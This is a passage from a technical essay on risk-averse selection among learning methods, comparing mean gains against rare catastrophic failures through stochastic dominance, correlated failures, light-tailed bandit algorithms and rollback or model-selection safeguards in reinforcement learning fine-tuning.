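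Neither A nor B dominates the other, because which one has the smaller average shortfall depends on the target. With a target of 0, the average shortfall is practically zero for A and 3 points for B. With a target of 12, it is 7 points for A and 3.6 for B. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński note that an option can't dominate one with a higher mean, so A can't dominate B as long as B's mean is higher.

This changes once B's failure rate passes 9.7%. If none of A's runs loses more than 60 points or gains more than 12, A then has second-order dominance over B, so every risk-averse user should choose A. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) explain why this happens when two options have the same mean. If probability moves from the centre of a distribution to its tails without changing the mean, every risk-averse person prefers the original distribution. They prove that this shift is equivalent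 to adding random noise to the original, but not to having a higher variance, so some risk-averse people may still be better off with the higher-variance option when the means are equal.

### Where the rules disagree

If B's failed runs lost only 11 points instead of 60, its mean would be 10.9 and its standard deviation 5.0. The rules would then give different answers:

| Rule | Failed runs lose 60 | Failed runs lose 11 |
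|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | B | B |
| Highest mean, with lost points counting 2.5 times | A | B |
| Highest mean minus half a standard deviation | A | B |
| Lowest rate of losses above 10 points | A | A |
| Highest CVaR for the worst 5% | A | A |
| Second-order dominance | Neither | Neither |

The last two rules that choose A ignore the 95% of runs in which B does much better. That makes sense if a loss of more than 10 points would bankrupt the user. The second rule is better for a user who can absorb an 11-point loss, because it counts every run and requires the user to state how much worse a loss is than a gain.

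### How many independent runs the user will live through

A user with many independent runs can expect good and bad results to partly cancel out. The table compares the total gains of A and B:

| Number of runs | At least one failure of B | B's total below the baseline's | B's total below A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% | 32% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% | 23% |
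| 100 | 99% | practically never | 3% |

As the number of runs grows, the chance that B ends behind A first rises and then falls. B usually gains 7 points on A per run, and a single failure erases about ten runs of those gains, so one failure in ten runs leaves the two about level. Over 100 runs, B would need about ten failures to fall behind, but it averages five.

B is more likely than not to finish ahead for every number of runs in the table, but this is a poor reason to choose it. Samuelson points out that someone who always picks the option more likely to leave them better off would also accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule can even produce circular preferences, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

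The colleague who refused Samuelson's bet offered to accept 100 such bets in a row, since the law of averages would make a gain almost certain. Samuelson calls this a fallacy. Repeating the bet makes a loss less likely but increases the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson proves that someone who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth they might reach should also refuse any series of them. They would want to skip the last bet however the earlier ones turned out, then the one before it for the same reason, and so on back to the first.

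The same argument applies to A and B. A user with the smooth utility function above and a = 0.02 should prefer A even for 1,000 runs, although B would almost certainly finish thousands of points ahead. This gives most people reason to doubt that their risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. Samuelson acknowledges that the theorem does not apply if the bet becomes acceptable at higher levels of wealth. A user who minds only an overall loss can therefore reasonably choose A for one run and B for 1,000.

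Samuelson advises dividing the risk instead of repeating it. His colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. Similarly, a company could train 100 independent copies of B and use each for 1% of its business. Its mean gain would still be 8.4 points, but the standard deviation would fall from 15.7 to 1.6, and one failed copy would lower the company's result by 0.6 points instead of 60.

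### Independent and shared failures

Dividing the risk works only if the copies do not fail together. If every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average of n runs is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For 1,000 copies of B, this gives 0.5 points if they are independent and 5.0 points if their correlation is only 0.1. Adding more copies would hardly reduce the second figure. If one trained model is installed everywhere, as in the hospital example at the start, the correlation is 1 and all the copies count as a single run.

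Markowitz made the same point about shares, whose returns are too closely related for the law of large numbers to remove all the risk. Sixty railway shares are less diversified than sixty shares from different industries. *Markowitz Revisited* (Markowitz, 1976) calls this limit on diversification the "law of the average covariance". Separately trained copies of an adaptive system can be related too, for example if they share a base model or training data. In Sahu and Pandey's hardest case, the batch of training data explained 48% of the variance. If B's runs shared a batch with that much influence, the standard deviation of their average could not fall below about 10.9 points, however many copies the company trained.

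Even when failures are independent, the company and its customers can have different interests. A company with 1,000 independently trained copies can count on an average gain close to 8.4, but each customer still has a 5% chance of losing 60 points. The company can compensate customers for lost money but not for lost cures, and patients care more about their own hospital's result than about the average.

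### The case for B

A risk-neutral user whose score already includes all the harm should choose B, because its mean is 3.4 points per run higher than A's. Adding a penalty for variation would count the harm twice, since the mean already includes the 60-point loss.

Volatility can also be useful to someone who can test a trained system before using it. If a developer trains one copy of B and goes back to the baseline whenever the copy fails the test, the mean gain rises from 8.4 to 11.4. Even if the test misses one failed copy in five, the mean gain is 10.8, and the developer ends up using a harmful copy only 1% of the time. If the developer trains two copies and keeps the better one, both fail only once in 400 tries, and the mean gain is 11.8. Training two copies of A and keeping the better one would add only about 0.6 points to its mean of 5.

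Selecting the best of several trained copies can produce a good system even when the training method has no average benefit. In the card-game study by Zou and colleagues, one network was clearly stronger than its baseline, although the training method did not help on average. The developer has to confirm the chosen copy's strength in a fresh test, as Zou and colleagues did. Selection does not help if the system learns while it serves people, because the harm is done before anyone can compare the copies. However, some algorithms run several learners at once and shift work to the better ones.

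Human review has a similar effect. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the agent reliability study, distinguishes agents that assist people from agents that replace them. Moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant, because the programmer can check its suggestions and discard the bad ones. An agent that handles customers on its own needs much higher reliability, and the summary calls unpredictable failures in 10% of cases unacceptable for such uses.

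A steady system can also perform poorly, like the consistent but inaccurate agents in the Princeton study. A system that copied the baseline exactly would never score below it, so a user who looked only at the failure rate would have no reason to prefer A to that copy.

### Severe harm as a hard limit

Rabanser and colleagues argue that avoiding severe safety violations should be a hard constraint, which a system has to meet whatever its other advantages. They draw on safety engineering, where a part that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly. On this view, if B's failures were severe, no mean would be high enough to make up for them.

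One objection to a limit of zero is that it would forbid every system, including the baseline, because no number of clean runs can prove that a failure is impossible. A limit of zero also conflicts with continuity, one of the conditions behind expected utility. Under continuity, a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking for a better result otherwise, and people take such chances when they drive to work.

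The industries that Rabanser and colleagues take as models also accept some risk. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. SIL 4, the strictest level of an industrial safety standard, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to show that a system meets the SIL 4 limit, so in practice testers must also analyze how the system can fail.

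Any failure-rate limit above zero still implies a judgment about how bad a failure is. Suppose a user chooses between A and a version of B with a lower failure rate, and sets a limit of 1%. Rejecting B at 1.1% makes sense only if a failure loses more than about 624 points, and accepting it at 0.9% only if a failure loses less than about 766. If B's good runs gained 50 points instead of 12, rejecting it at 1.1% would make sense only if the same failure lost more than 4,000 points. A user would avoid this inconsistency by directly choosing how many points to subtract for a failure.

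With a limit on failures, nobody has to agree on how many points to deduct for a leaked medical record, and a developer can't justify a dangerous system by overstating its benefits. The limit also protects people who would suffer from a failure without sharing in the gains. It is therefore most useful when a failure could severely harm people other than the user, while users can weigh losses that fall only on themselves.

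The limit should take the baseline into account. If the current system does severe harm in 2% of its runs, a fixed limit of 1% would block a replacement that does so in 1.5%, and the more harmful system would stay in use.

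## Designs that give up some average performance for fewer bad runs

A bandit algorithm that tries every option more often is less likely to abandon the best one after an unlucky start. The extra trials slightly reduce its reward in almost every run. Bandit theory describes how much expected regret an algorithm must incur to reduce the risk of a very bad run by a given amount.

### Exploring more

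Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB, which picks the option with the highest average that is still plausible. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, the modified algorithm picks the option with the highest value of

observed average + √(2(1 + b) · ln t / n)

where t is the current round, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the option, and the designer chooses b. Ordinary KL-UCB has b = 0. With a larger b, the algorithm tries each inferior option about 1 + b times as often, which multiplies expected regret by 1 + b. In return, the tail becomes lighter:

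P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x^(1+b)

With a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, setting b = 1 doubles expected regret from about 37 to 74. In return, a regret ten times as large is roughly 100 times less likely, instead of 10 times. This is because the algorithm now sets the best option aside only after twice as many poor rewards, and since rewards are independent, the probability of getting that many is roughly the square of the original probability.

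More exploration also leaves a margin for wrong assumptions. If the true variance is σ² instead of 1, the same reasoning gives a tail exponent of −(1 + b)/σ². With b = 1, the variance can be as high as 2 before the tail becomes heavier than 1/x, whereas ordinary KL-UCB has no margin above 1. If the assumptions are correct, b = 1 also stops the standard deviation of regret from growing as a power of T.

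### Exponentially light tails

This algorithm's tail still falls only as a power of x, however large b is. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) asked whether an algorithm could do much better. They call an algorithm light-tailed if its probability of losing a fixed share of T falls at least as fast as exp(−C · T^β) on every problem, for some positive C and β.

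They prove that no algorithm can be light-tailed if its expected regret grows more slowly than every power of T on each fixed problem. Such an algorithm abandons a poor-looking option after relatively few trials, so a short series of unlucky rewards can make it abandon the best option, and the probability of such a series is never exponentially small. But a light-tailed algorithm can still have a worst-case expected regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order.

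Their design changes the exploration bonus, the amount an algorithm adds to an option's observed average. If the noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of σ, and η is a tuning parameter, the two bonuses are

standard: σ · √(η · ln T / n)  and  new: σ · √(η · T · ln T) / n

The new bonus is √(T/n) times the standard one. For 10,000 rounds, σ = 1 and η = 4, this gives:

| Times the algorithm has tried the option | Standard bonus | New bonus |
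|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 607 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The new bonus is so large at first that the algorithm keeps trying every option regardless of early rewards. It can drop the best option only after on the order of √T poor rewards, whereas KL-UCB can drop it after about log T. Later, the new bonus shrinks faster than the standard one, so the algorithm settles on the option that looks best.

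With K options, Simchi-Levi and colleagues divide the new bonus by √K and obtain

P(R(T) > x) ≤ exp(−Ω(x/√(KT)))

where Ω(x/√(KT)) stands for at least a constant times x/√(KT), once x is large enough. The bound holds for all problems whose options have averages between 0 and 1 and whose noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. They also prove that no algorithm with the best worst-case regret can have a faster rate of decay in T.

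This guarantee is useful only for long runs. For two options and η = 4, the explicit formula's upper bound on the probability of a regret of 5,000 in 10,000 rounds is above 1, which is uninformative. For a regret of 500,000 in a million rounds, the bound is less than 1 in 10^90.

The design has much higher regret on easy problems. With a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, an algorithm using the new bonus with η = 4 would try the inferior option about 1,070 times if the observed averages were exact, incurring a regret of about 530. The standard bonus with the same η would give a regret of about 59.

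A smaller η reduces the loss in average reward. In simulations of 500 rounds with two options averaging 0.2 and 0.8, Simchi-Levi and colleagues tried four values of σ√η and ran each algorithm 5,000 times. The highest possible expected reward was 400. The new design's best mean reward was 393.3, at the smallest value (0.1), and the standard design's was 390.2, at the largest (0.8). With less exploration, many runs of the standard design earned around 100, the expected reward for always choosing the worse option, while the new design had almost no such runs. The new design did not have a lower mean than the standard design when both were well tuned, but it could when poorly tuned. With four options and σ√η = 0.8, its mean was 309.7, compared with 369.3 for the standard design.

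### The whole trade-off

*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, by the same three researchers, derives the lightest possible tail for every combination of worst-case regret and regret on a fixed problem. If an algorithm's expected regret on each fixed problem grows as T^β, its probability of incurring regret equal to a fixed share of T can fall as fast as exp(−c · T^β), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, but no faster. The exponent grows at the same rate as the expected regret the designer accepts. KL-UCB follows the same pattern, since its expected regret grows as log T and its probability of such a large regret falls as about 1/T, which equals exp(−log T).

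| Design | Expected regret on a fixed problem grows as | Chance of losing a fixed share of T falls roughly as |
|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB | log T | 1/T |
| KL-UCB with b = 1 | 2 log T | 1/T² |
| Intermediate design, β = 1/4 | T^0.25 | exp(−c · T^0.25) |
| New bonus, β = 1/2 | √T | exp(−c · √T) |

The exponent also depends on whether the algorithm knows the length of the run, T, in advance. On a fixed problem, it can be of order T^β for every large regret x if the algorithm knows T, but only of order x^β if it doesn't. For a regret of 10,000 in a million rounds and β = 1/2, the exponents are 1,000 and 100, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. An algorithm that doesn't know how long it will run cannot explore early on as though it had a million rounds ahead, so it is more likely to lose moderate amounts. Guarantees that concern only the worst case don't differ in this way.

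The October 2025 revision of *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* adds that a special case of the design matches the rule that the Go-playing program AlphaGo used to search through possible moves. The researchers suggest that their theory helps explain why that rule worked well.

### Unknown reward scales

KL-UCB requires the family of reward distributions to be known, and the new bonus requires the averages to lie in a known range. Gupta and colleagues developed EL-F, an algorithm that requires neither. Whenever it has tried some option fewer than g(t) times by round t, it tries the least-tried option. Otherwise it picks the option with the highest score based on the rewards so far. This forced exploration prevents one bad first reward from permanently ruling out the best option.

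The designer chooses the function g, which must grow faster than log t, if only slightly. For rewards whose tails are at most exponential, expected regret is then at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant that depends on the problem and may be large. For two options with normally distributed rewards, a common variance of σ² and a function g that grows slowly enough,

P(R(T) > cT) ≈ exp(−g(T) · Δ²/(2σ²))

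for any c below the gap Δ. The formula is accurate to leading order in the exponent. It is roughly the probability that the average of g(T) rewards from the better option comes out too low by Δ. Gupta and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same limit on expected regret across all such problems can have a better exponent.

With g(t) = (ln t)², a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, EL-F tries each option at least 85 times and loses about 42 in total reward by doing so. If the variance is 1, the formula gives a risk of 1 in 40,000. If the variance is 4, the risk rises to 1 in 14, but it falls to 1 in 390 over a million rounds. KL-UCB designed for a variance of 1 would have a tail probability of about T^(−0.25) when the variance is 4, or 1 in 32 over a million rounds. EL-F's advantage is that the designer doesn't have to guess the variance, although the risk still depends on it.

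### Staying close to a pre-trained policy

No comparable theorems cover the training of neural networks, so the evidence for safeguards there comes mainly from experiments. Developers often train a program on recorded data first and then let it continue learning by trial and error. Its performance can collapse soon after this switch because it estimates the value of each action from past data, and those estimates can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations.

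Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, add a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained policy. The program maximises

estimated value − β(t) · KL(current policy, pre-trained policy)

The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' choices differ in situations the program has recently met. The weight β(t) is highest at the start, so the safeguard acts from the beginning rather than only after problems appear. The weight falls steadily to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 of 400,000 steps, depending on the task.

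They compared ANCHOR with other methods on six simulated tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot through a maze, with five seeds each and no access to the original data. They measured the drop from the initial success rate to the lowest one in the first 100,000 steps. They call this drop "catastrophic failure" whatever its size. If the pre-trained policy is the baseline, the drop is the loss against it at the worst moment. Averaged over the six tasks, the results in percent were:

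| Method | Success at the start | Largest early drop | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 45.7 | 11.7 | 95.7 |
| WSRL | 45.0 | 36.7 | 84.2 |
| PORL | 48.8 | 47.3 | 79.2 |
| Cal-QL | 44.3 | 34.5 | 69.2 |
| CQL | 41.3 | 38.5 | 61.7 |
| IQL | 27.8 | 23.7 | 18.5 |

PORL temporarily lost nearly all its initial ability but ended well above its starting level, so a test at the end of training would have missed the collapse. ANCHOR had the smallest average drop and the best average result at the end. It took about 16% longer to train than CQL, the method it builds on.

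Part of ANCHOR's lead may come from tuning, because Cho and colleagues chose the best of 18 combinations of settings for each environment. The early window, the first 100,000 steps, also leaves out some later losses. On one kitchen task, ANCHOR's largest drop was 3 points in that window but 22 points over the whole run, so the worst losses came while the penalty was fading or after it had gone.

Keeping the penalty at full strength throughout also prevented early collapse, but it sometimes limited the final success rate and so reduced average performance, especially where the pre-trained policy was not already strong. The penalty helped little when the pre-trained policy had almost no ability to begin with. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that five seeds may be too few to show rare failures.

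### Adjusting exploration noise

A program that learns by trial and error has to vary its actions, but too much random variation can damage skills it already has. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, adjust the amount of random variation at every step. They use one signal for how unfamiliar the situation is and another for how competent the program seems to be. They treat competence as low if the estimated value is low or if five separate value estimates disagree.

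| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Familiar situation | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The numbers are noise levels, so the controller adds noise where the program is uncertain and removes most of it where the program is already competent. This protects existing skills by leaving them mostly undisturbed, not by making the program cautious in new situations.

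Yardımcı and Çoğurcu trained SmolVLA, a robot-control model with 450 million parameters, on seven simulated tasks at once. They compared the controller against a fixed noise level of 0.25 and against noise levels that a small network learned during training. They counted a task as collapsed if its success rate, averaged over the last five tests, was less than half its starting value. The model's overall success rate was 64.8% before training.

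| Noise | Success in each of three runs (%) | Change from the start (points) | Runs with a collapsed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 58.5, 56.4, 58.9 | −6.3, −8.4, −5.9 | 0 of 3 |
| Fixed | 31.6, 47.2, 51.0 | −33.2, −17.6, −13.8 | 2 of 3 |
| Learned | 31.7, 16.9, 26.2 | −33.1, −47.9, −38.6 | 3 of 3 |

All nine runs ended below the starting model, so it would have been better not to train it further. With a failure threshold of 10 points, all six runs of the other methods would count as catastrophic failures and none of the controller's three would. But with only three runs per method, the difference in collapsed runs between the controller and fixed noise has a p-value of 0.40, and even a split of three to zero would have given 0.10.

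The controller's noise level averaged about 0.24, so it did not simply use less noise. A fixed level of 0.15 prevented collapse in one run but not in another. The result may also depend on low numerical precision, which left 96% of the weights in the trained part of the model unchanged over three consecutive rounds of updates. In a single run with higher precision, three of the seven tasks collapsed under the controller, and all seven collapsed with fixed noise. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu found no clear benefit over fixed noise on eight other tasks with different models, and the controller did clearly worse on two of them.

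### Testing updates and undoing them

An older safeguard tests each new version of a policy before adopting it. Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, applied it to TD3, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots. TD3 can find an excellent policy and soon lose it. Their version keeps a reference policy fixed while training continues. Every 10,000 or 50,000 steps, it runs the reference and the new policy for ten episodes each, and replaces the reference only if a t-test shows with 80% to 90% confidence that the new policy is better.

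Over five seeds per task, this made individual runs steadier on most tasks and gave the highest average performance later in training, although ordinary TD3 learned faster at first. The tests use up experience that could go into training. In a pole-balancing task, an episode with the best possible score lasts 1,000 steps. Two sets of ten such episodes take 20,000 steps for every 10,000 steps of training, so testing could use two-thirds of all steps. Running fewer episodes would use less experience but make real improvements harder to recognise. At 80% confidence, the test would also accept about one in five new policies that were exactly as good as the old one, and a somewhat smaller share of those that were slightly worse.

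*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) describes a check that takes much less computation and runs after every update. The method measures the network's average loss (its prediction error) on 16 fixed examples and compares it with a moving average from earlier accepted updates. If the loss exceeds that average by more than a set tolerance ε, the program rejects the update and restores the last accepted weights. It also restores the optimizer's internal state, which could otherwise carry the bad update's effects into later steps.

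With training batches of 128 examples, as in Or's image experiments, the check would add roughly 4% to the computation, assuming a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. The program also has to store a second copy of the network and the optimizer state.

To test the method, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten consecutive steps in the middle of training. Over 20 seeds, an image classifier's loss rose less and recovered faster with the check than without it, and a small text model gave similar results. This shows that the check can handle a sudden, extreme fault, but not that it would catch the failures that arise in ordinary training. Or's guarantee also allows the loss to rise slowly. Each accepted update can raise the limit on the loss by up to ε, so after 100 accepted updates the limit can be as high as the starting loss plus 100ε.

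### Running several copies

A designer can train several copies at once and give more of the training episodes to those that do well, instead of repairing a failing run. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) uses a selector that estimates each copy's total regret so far and gives the next episode to the copy with the lowest estimate. If a copy's average reward falls too far below that of the best copy, the selector doubles a multiplier in that copy's regret estimate, so the copy gets fewer episodes from then on.

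The selector needs at least one good copy. If each copy fails with probability γ and the failures are independent, all M copies fail with probability γ^M. To keep this below δ, the designer needs

M = log δ / log γ, rounded up

For γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 2.3, so the designer needs three copies. All three fail with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. However, the upper bound on regret has a term that grows in proportion to M, because the selector has to run every copy for some episodes to find out how good it is. The copies also don't share data, so each learns from only part of the experience.

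Afshar and Pacchiano prove this result for copies with different seeds, but their experiments use copies with different network designs or learning rates. In one set of experiments, the selector chose among three network designs on four Atari games and performed about as well as the best design alone. It still used the weakest design, which failed in almost all the games, for 19% to 28% of the episodes. That would be a serious drawback if every episode affected a real customer.

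The calculation for three copies does not hold if the copies can fail for the same reason. Suppose each copy still fails 5% of the time, but in 1% of cases a shared cause, such as a bad batch of training data, makes all three fail. The remaining failures are independent.

| Copies | All fail, independent failures | All fail, with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
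| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

With the shared cause, three copies fail together about 80 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 1%. Three copies meet the target of 0.001 only if shared causes account for fewer than about one in 57 of a copy's failures. This is hard to meet when the copies start from the same pre-trained model or learn from the same data. Giving each copy its own batch of data would remove one shared cause, but the copies would still share any flaw in the base model or in the reward that the selector uses to compare them.

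### Weak baselines and missed failures

When a safeguard reverts to an earlier system, it can do no better than that system, and it reverts only if something detects the problem. Each of these detectors can miss a failure. Sixteen examples may not include the skill a network is losing, and ten episodes may not include the situation in which a policy fails. A selector that compares rewards will not detect a leak of private data if the leak does not affect the reward.

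False alarms, in which a test rejects a good copy, reduce average performance. A developer who tests each copy of System B before using it, and misses one failed copy in five, gains 10.8 points on average. If the test also rejects one good copy in ten, the mean gain falls to 9.7. If it rejects more than 21% of good copies, the mean gain is lower than with no test, although the developer still uses far fewer harmful copies.

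Late detection limits the size of a failure but may not prevent it. If a monitor stops each failing run of System B at 15 points below the baseline, and the run ends with that loss, the mean gain rises to 10.7 points. The failure rate stays at 5% because a 15-point loss still exceeds the 10-point threshold. To lower the failure rate, the monitor would have to act before the loss reached 10 points, when a failing run is harder to distinguish from an ordinary fluctuation.
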